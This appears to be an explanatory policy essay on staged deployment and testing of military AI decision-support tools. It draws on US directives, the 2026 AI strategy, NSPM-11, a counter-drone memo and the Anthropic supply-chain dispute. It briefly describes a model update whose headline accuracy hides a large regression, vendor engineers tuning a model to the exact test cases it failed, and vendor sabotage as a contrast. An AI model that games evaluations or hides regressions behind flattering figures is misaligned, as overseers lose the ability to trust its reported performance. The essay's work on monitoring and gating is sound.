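A system on a US government network also needs an authority to operate. To grant it, an official reviews the system's security controls and formally accepts the remaining cybersecurity risk. This authorization is not evidence that the system's outputs are correct, although its name suggests a general permission to use the system and a vendor may present it that way.

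An update may mainly affect one of the two decisions. Suppose a new version of the assistant has the same account, network connections and permissions as the old one but no longer recognizes one brigade's abbreviations. Its miss rate has jumped even though its security has barely changed. A patch to the assistant's encryption software, on the other hand, may need a careful security review without changing what the assistant flags. An evidence file should therefore have a separate entry for each decision, with its own official and expiry date.

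The department's rules also treat the subjects separately. Testing for cyber weaknesses during development has its own manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). The September 2026 instruction on software requires some of the records that both decisions need. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. That covers the AI that helped write the assistant's code, but the headquarters would still have to record for itself which version of the assistant flagged which report.

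### Why most decision support escapes the weapons review

The United States has a demanding review process for some military AI. Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous systems before formal development begins and again before fielding.

A drone that picks and strikes vehicles by itself may need the senior review. If a program instead ranks the same vehicles for an officer, who then orders a strike by a piloted aircraft, the review is not required, because the program is software that advises a person and the aircraft is an ordinary weapon. Yet if the officer accepts the top-ranked vehicle nearly every time, a ranking error could kill the same people as an error by the drone. Manual 5000.101 reflects this boundary between weapons and advisory software by requiring test plans to satisfy the directive only "when applicable".

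A language model that ranks targets for a commander can therefore fall outside both the weapons review and the manual's test procedures. It remains subject to the law of war, security rules and any requirements of its own organization, but neither of the two most specific American rules would require a gate between stages. What those rules cover may also change. Just Security describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the White House has ordered a review of the directive.

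Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, matches the level of scrutiny to the risk. It applies to AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon, and requires the main defence organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Under a risk-based rule like this, casualty flags could need more senior approval than fuel flags, even though the same assistant produces both. But somebody has to rate the risk, and a team in a hurry has a reason to rate it low. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, also cover more than weapons. They include reliability and the ability to switch a system off, but they do not specify who must approve a system at each level of risk.

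### Demoting the assistant after an update

Suppose the assistant has reached human-approval mode with version 2.3. The vendor then switches off that version and replaces it with version 2.4. The commander's permission named version 2.3, so it lapses at once. The software returns the assistant to shadow mode by stopping it from submitting drafts and hiding its flags.

About ten urgent reports arrive in the 12 hours of that night, and duty officers working without the assistant miss about three in ten, or more if they have grown used to its flags. The gate should therefore require extra readers whenever the assistant is off.

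Overnight, evaluators run version 2.4 on 20,000 archived reports that the vendor has never seen, 1,000 of them urgent, and compare the results with those stored for version 2.3.

| | Version 2.3 | Version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports missed, of 1,000 | 5 | 23 |
| False alarms | 700 | 514 |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| Casualty reports missed from one brigade, of 40 | 0 | 19 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise version 2.4 as more accurate than version 2.3. It raises fewer false alarms and, apart from one brigade's casualty reports, misses four urgent reports instead of five. But it misses almost half the casualty reports from that brigade, which abbreviates "wounded" in its own way.

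On Tuesday morning the commander has to choose a mode, and can return the assistant to advisory mode under a new, shorter permission. The screen then marks that brigade's casualty reports "not assessed", and officers read each of them in full. Outside those reports, version 2.4 misses fewer than 1% of urgent reports, while officers without flags miss 30%. A rigid rule would keep the assistant in shadow mode until it had repeated every test, but hiding all its flags for weeks would probably do more harm than showing them.

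Drafting stays off because the replay tested the system's flags but not its draft requests. Version 2.4 might flag a casualty correctly but put the wrong map reference in the request. The next table shows how much of the old evidence still counts.

| Evidence collected on version 2.3 | Does it apply to version 2.4? | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Misses and false alarms | No | The overnight replay, then continued scoring of live flags |
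| Flags on the one brigade's casualty reports | No | After a fix, 59 new casualty reports with no misses |
| How officers treat flags | Mostly, since the officers and the screen are the same | One replay session with planted errors |
| Accuracy of drafts | No | 299 drafts in shadow mode, compared with the requests officers write themselves |
| Limits on data access | Yes, if the database enforces them | A short test with false reports that contain hidden instructions |

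Officers write about 20 requests a day, so the comparison of drafts takes about 15 days. If the drafts contain no serious errors, the commander can decide whether to restore human-approval mode for everything except the one brigade's casualties. That brigade sends 40 casualty reports in 50 days, so collecting 59 new ones takes about 74 days, and even if the system missed none, the result would support only a miss rate below 5%. Reports from exercises could shorten the wait, but they would be weaker evidence.

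The evaluators also have to be careful about what they tell the vendor, because once its engineers have seen the 19 missed reports, they can tune the model to those exact messages. Those reports then belong with the training data, and the evaluators need new ones to test whether the fix works on cases the engineers haven't seen.

The headquarters could have avoided most of this with a contract that required the vendor to give notice and keep the old version running for 90 days. Version 2.4 could then have run in shadow mode while officers kept using version 2.3. Where possible, returning to an earlier version is usually better than demotion, because the earlier version already has a record. Returning to it doesn't help if the change was in the reports rather than the software.

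Gradual problems like that need a trigger based on results. At 140 urgent reports a week, an assistant with a true miss rate of 1% would miss five or more in about one week out of 73. If its miss rate rose to 5%, it would have an 83% chance of missing at least five in the first week. A stricter limit of three misses would catch problems sooner, but it would demote an assistant with the 1% rate about once every six weeks, and officers would soon treat demotions as a nuisance. Either limit works only if the headquarters keeps following up some unflagged reports.

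## Do the stages survive orders to deploy quickly?

The commander in the last example could spend 74 days collecting casualty reports from one brigade because nobody had set a deadline, but officials in the US Department of Defense now have many deadlines. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered them to adopt AI faster, and President Donald Trump added to the pressure in June. By one account, the department's operational test office had already lost about half its staff.

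### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* on January 9. It commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" force through seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and Agent Network (Department of War, 2026). Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to arrange a first demonstration by the system's intended users.

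Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors so that the department can deploy each new model within 30 days of its public release. He made this a primary criterion for choosing models. He also ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. Manual 5000.101, the test manual discussed earlier, is department policy, so the board could presumably waive it.

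The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, authorities to operate, testing and certification, among other things. This is ambiguous because an official could remove a blocker to testing by giving testers more computers or by skipping the test. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said barriers in areas including testing "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

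His general position is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may well be true of a chatbot that summarizes the rules on leave. For an agent that drafts strike requests, whether it is true depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how many of those errors the reviewers catch.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It has four "pillars", which push in different directions.

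| Pillar | What Trump ordered | Likely effect on staged deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers | Pressure to shorten each stage |
| Adaptation | Use commercial or open-source AI from varied suppliers, suited to its intended use | More models and versions to test |
| Assurance | Ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test it rigorously | A basis for requiring gates |
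| Accountability | Bar censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | Commanders and agency heads answer for meeting these obligations |

The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement would have helped the headquarters in the last example, whose vendor switched off version 2.3 and replaced it with version 2.4.

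Trump also repealed National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy, and its associated guidance. He gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, so agencies may have had neither policy in the meantime. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls the new memorandum's language on civil liberties "lip service".

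The memorandum gives defense and intelligence leaders 120 days, until October 3, to prepare standard methods for testing national security AI, and requires them to submit these to White House officials before publishing anything. The lack of a public document would therefore not show that they missed the deadline. Common methods would let one headquarters compare its results with another's, but each would still have to decide how many misses to accept.

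The memorandum's public text sets no one-month deadline for deploying new models, although Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum mandates one. They may have been thinking of the January strategy, which sets a 30-day target. The memorandum provides for a classified annex that could contain a deadline, but they don't cite one. They also object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding for it. It does name the officials who must write the test methods, but not who will test a particular system or who can stop its deployment.

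### The overdue weapons directive

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, and told him to review it every year. No revised directive has been found as of early December 2026, though the department may have issued one without publishing it. Nobody outside the department can therefore tell what a revision would change.

On the public record, the 2023 version therefore still applies. Breaking Defense reported that this version added ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

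CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, some targeting software might need the senior review from which advisory systems are now exempt. A different revision could keep that exemption and loosen the review for weapons. The memorandum's call for "deliberate adoption" that respects the chain of command is compatible with either revision.

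The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes the directive's wording more important. NDTV reports that, according to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

Because the directive is a policy, officials can change or waive it without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers can make waivers more visible by requiring notification by statute. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, for example, was drafted to add this requirement to federal law.

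### Who is left to do the testing

Gates need evaluators, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has too few. They report that in May 2025 Hegseth cut the operational test office's staff roughly in half and gave the office seven days to make the change. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list, though some removals may be routine because programs do not stay on the list forever. The Responsible AI Office began building clearer test processes in spring 2026, then lost people to a buyout program and a return-to-office order.

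Congress had authorized three bodies that could help: a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI across the department, and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for oversight. Kane and Chaudhry write that by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for all three and established none of them.

They also report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects. The strategy did set that deadline, six months after January 9. But the department announced Agent Network's tools in June, and GenAI.mil was in wide use by July, so at least two of the seven projects had produced something. Neither fact shows that a project demonstrated what the strategy required.

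The account of the cuts, the missed demonstrations and the missing bodies comes from a commentary that argues for more testing capacity, so it is weaker evidence than an audit or a personnel record would be. The Government Accountability Office's survey found uncertainty about monitoring, which supports the general concern.

The department may also soon combine testing with fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a planned command for autonomous systems and lists an existing task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give such a command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside the operators would learn about faults sooner, but they would report to the commander whose deployment they could delay.

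*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders want the command operating by October 1, 2027. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

### Conditional approval in the counter-drone memo

On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone systems, which detect drones or bring them down. Many of these systems may not use AI, but the memo shows how an organization can act urgently while still limiting what it permits.

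ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that when tests show low or manageable risk, the memo requires officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that troops can use a system while the longer-term paperwork continues. The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews of weapons should take ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. The memo leaves existing rules on operational use unchanged.

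These approvals are a form of staging. For example, a base could use a new jammer for 60 days, only at night and away from a civilian airport, while testers gather evidence for a wider approval. The rule on repeated reviews also resembles the earlier advice to approve a named version for a stated use. The published accounts mention no independent evaluator or conditions for withdrawing an approval, so the memo falls short of a complete gate.

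If an approval authority does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office. The request is therefore escalated rather than approved by default, which keeps the process at level 5 on the ten-level scale.

The memo also makes it harder for officials to refuse a request. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that reviewers must treat delays as operational risks, and that any rejection needs a signed explanation, which goes to the task force speeding up counter-drone work. The accounts mention no matching requirement for approvals, so a busy reviewer could approve a doubtful request to avoid writing the explanation. Requiring a short signed reason for both decisions would remove that incentive and still make delays visible.

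Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated November 5. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials are to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews now go to the department's General Counsel through the legal adviser of the task force responsible for faster fielding, instead of through a deputy general counsel.

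### Who sets the outer limit?

A commander decides what a system may do within limits that others set. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of Defense disagreed about whether a vendor can set some of those limits.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first company to put a frontier AI model on classified government networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the company's two "red lines", which barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On March 3, 2026, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered its products removed within 180 days.

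The government argues that elected leaders, the law and the chain of command should decide what the military may do. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, and a company that can restrict the model has a say in the operation without answering to voters. Restrictions that come from a model's training are especially hard to plan around, because a commander can't tell exactly when they will apply. The January strategy therefore required officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.

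Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for opposing these uses, and that Hegseth had misused a national security law. A supplier that openly declares its limits lets the customer buy elsewhere, which is very different from secretly sabotaging a product. Such limits also have a practical argument in their favor if the only other restrictions are internal policies that a board can waive, because a contract term may still apply after the board waives them.

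Two courts reached different results because the department had used two statutes. In August, a federal judge in California set aside one designation, finding that its statute covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company enforcing contract terms in good faith. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, 2–1. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" the product under the second statute, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

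As of October 2026, contractors still had to comply with the second designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The California ruling also stood but did not lift the designation's restrictions. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Memorandum 11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its four pillars, but allows waivers of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The clause does not mention usage limits, but the assurance pillar bars vendors from having the ability to prevent use of a system.

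Neither of Anthropic's limits would have affected the field-report assistant. Fully autonomous weapons have more authority than any of the four modes allows, and the ban on mass surveillance concerns what a system is used for. The dispute matters for staged deployment mostly because, if vendors can set no limits, only the law and the department's own policies do. The quality of those policies and of the testing behind them then matters more. Kane and Chaudhry find it problematic to leave such decisions to companies, but they think weak testing undermines the government's claim to be the sole judge.

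### The case for speed

An official who approves a system that fails may lose a career over it, but will seldom face consequences for holding back a useful one for a year, and will probably never hear about the casualty it would have found. Left alone, reviewers will therefore tend to be too cautious. Recording each delay as a risk, as Hegseth does for counter-drone systems, makes the harm from waiting visible to somebody who can act on it.

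The old process was also poorly suited to language models. Kane and Chaudhry want more testing but agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. They report that a single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, and that none of the department decision-makers surveyed in mid-2026 reported a time under six months. A model may be obsolete before its reviewers finish. Meanwhile, officers use an older and perhaps worse version or turn to unvetted tools.

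Some faults appear only in use. Soldiers noticed, for example, that changing weather affected one of Maven's algorithms. Enemies also learn as they fight, and a force that updates its tools every month can respond to a new decoy or a new kind of drone much sooner than one that updates every two years.

### The case for gates

A faulty model repeats its error wherever people use it. If a new model misreads "wounded", every headquarters that installed the update has the problem on the same day, whereas one officer's misreading affects one desk. Officers who see the same wrong answer elsewhere may also take it as confirmation.

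A model's general quality is also a poor guide to its performance on a particular task. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Reading a field report is a different task, since the facts are in front of the model, and newer models may do better. But with a range that wide, an official can't infer a miss rate from a model's reputation.

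Deploying a system quickly can also leave it unused. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators bypass systems they don't trust, and operators have good reason to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified. Misplaced trust is worse. In 2003, Patriot crews trusted a system with a known fault that the Army had neither corrected nor trained them to expect.

Withdrawing a system becomes harder after a headquarters has reorganized around it. If the commander has moved half the duty officers to other work because the assistant reads the reports, returning it to an earlier stage leaves too few people to take over. A review before the officers are moved delays deployment by some weeks, but finding a problem afterward could leave casualty reports unread.

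### What fits into 30 days

Much of this disagreement comes from treating deployment as a single event. The January strategy calls for a schedule that enables deployment within 30 days, but does not specify how much authority a new model must have by then. A headquarters could have the model running in shadow mode, with no authority, on day 30. The table uses the busy headquarters' test times from earlier sections, allows a week for each decision, and assumes every test goes well.

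| Days after public release | What happens | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The new model starts reading live reports in shadow mode | None |
| 45 | It has processed about 300 urgent reports | None |
| 52 | The commander lets officers see its flags | Advisory |
| 81 | Evaluators finish comparing shifts with and without the flags, and have also scored its drafts | Advisory |
| 88 | The commander lets it submit drafts for approval | Human-approval |

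The quieter headquarters receives only eight urgent reports a day, so it would need more time or have to accept weaker evidence. In fifteen days it would receive 120. Zero misses among those would support a miss rate below about 2.5%, which could be enough for advisory mode if officers keep reading every report.

The timetable meets the 30-day target read literally, but it conflicts with Hegseth's statement in the same strategy that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". Under this timetable, a model is almost three months old before it can submit a draft. If vendors release a new model every month, the headquarters would have to skip some releases or test several at once.

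Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how often new models have serious faults. Suppose an older version is already advising, and the new one would help the headquarters catch two more urgent reports a day. Promoting it on day 30 instead of day 52 would let the headquarters catch 44 more reports over those 22 days. But if the new version has a hidden fault that makes the headquarters miss six more reports a day than it did with the older version, early promotion would add 132 missed reports. On average, promoting early catches more reports only if the chance of such a fault is below 25%.

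Instead of choosing between those dates, a commander could start by replaying archived reports overnight. That would probably expose a fault that large, so one day of testing could remove much of the risk that the other 21 days are meant to guard against. The longer run is still useful for finding faults the archive can't reveal, such as trouble with a new report format. For flags that officers check, limited use may be reasonable after the replay while the shadow run continues. The full sequence is easier to justify for drafts that could lead to a strike, because the reports caught can no longer be fairly weighed against the reports missed.

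Kane and Chaudhry offer a similar division for the department as a whole. They would make provisional security approval the default for fast-changing models and keep monitoring them afterward. However fast security approval became, they would still require a separate, independent test of whether the system does what its vendor claims. The department has added at least one check of its own while pushing for speed. MeriTalk reports that the department's September rule on human approval of critical AI-generated code is part of an instruction that aims to speed up delivery.

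The harder conflict is over funding. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure deployment speed for the pace-setting projects, and usage and mission impact for AI systems generally. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and impact. A system in shadow mode has no users among the people doing the work, so a manager who keeps an unproven assistant there for another month reports zero, while one who shows its flags to every duty officer reports hundreds. Under the strategy, the office defines "mission impact", so it could count urgent reports caught with and without the assistant, and credit a project for a shadow run that finds a serious fault before officers rely on the system.
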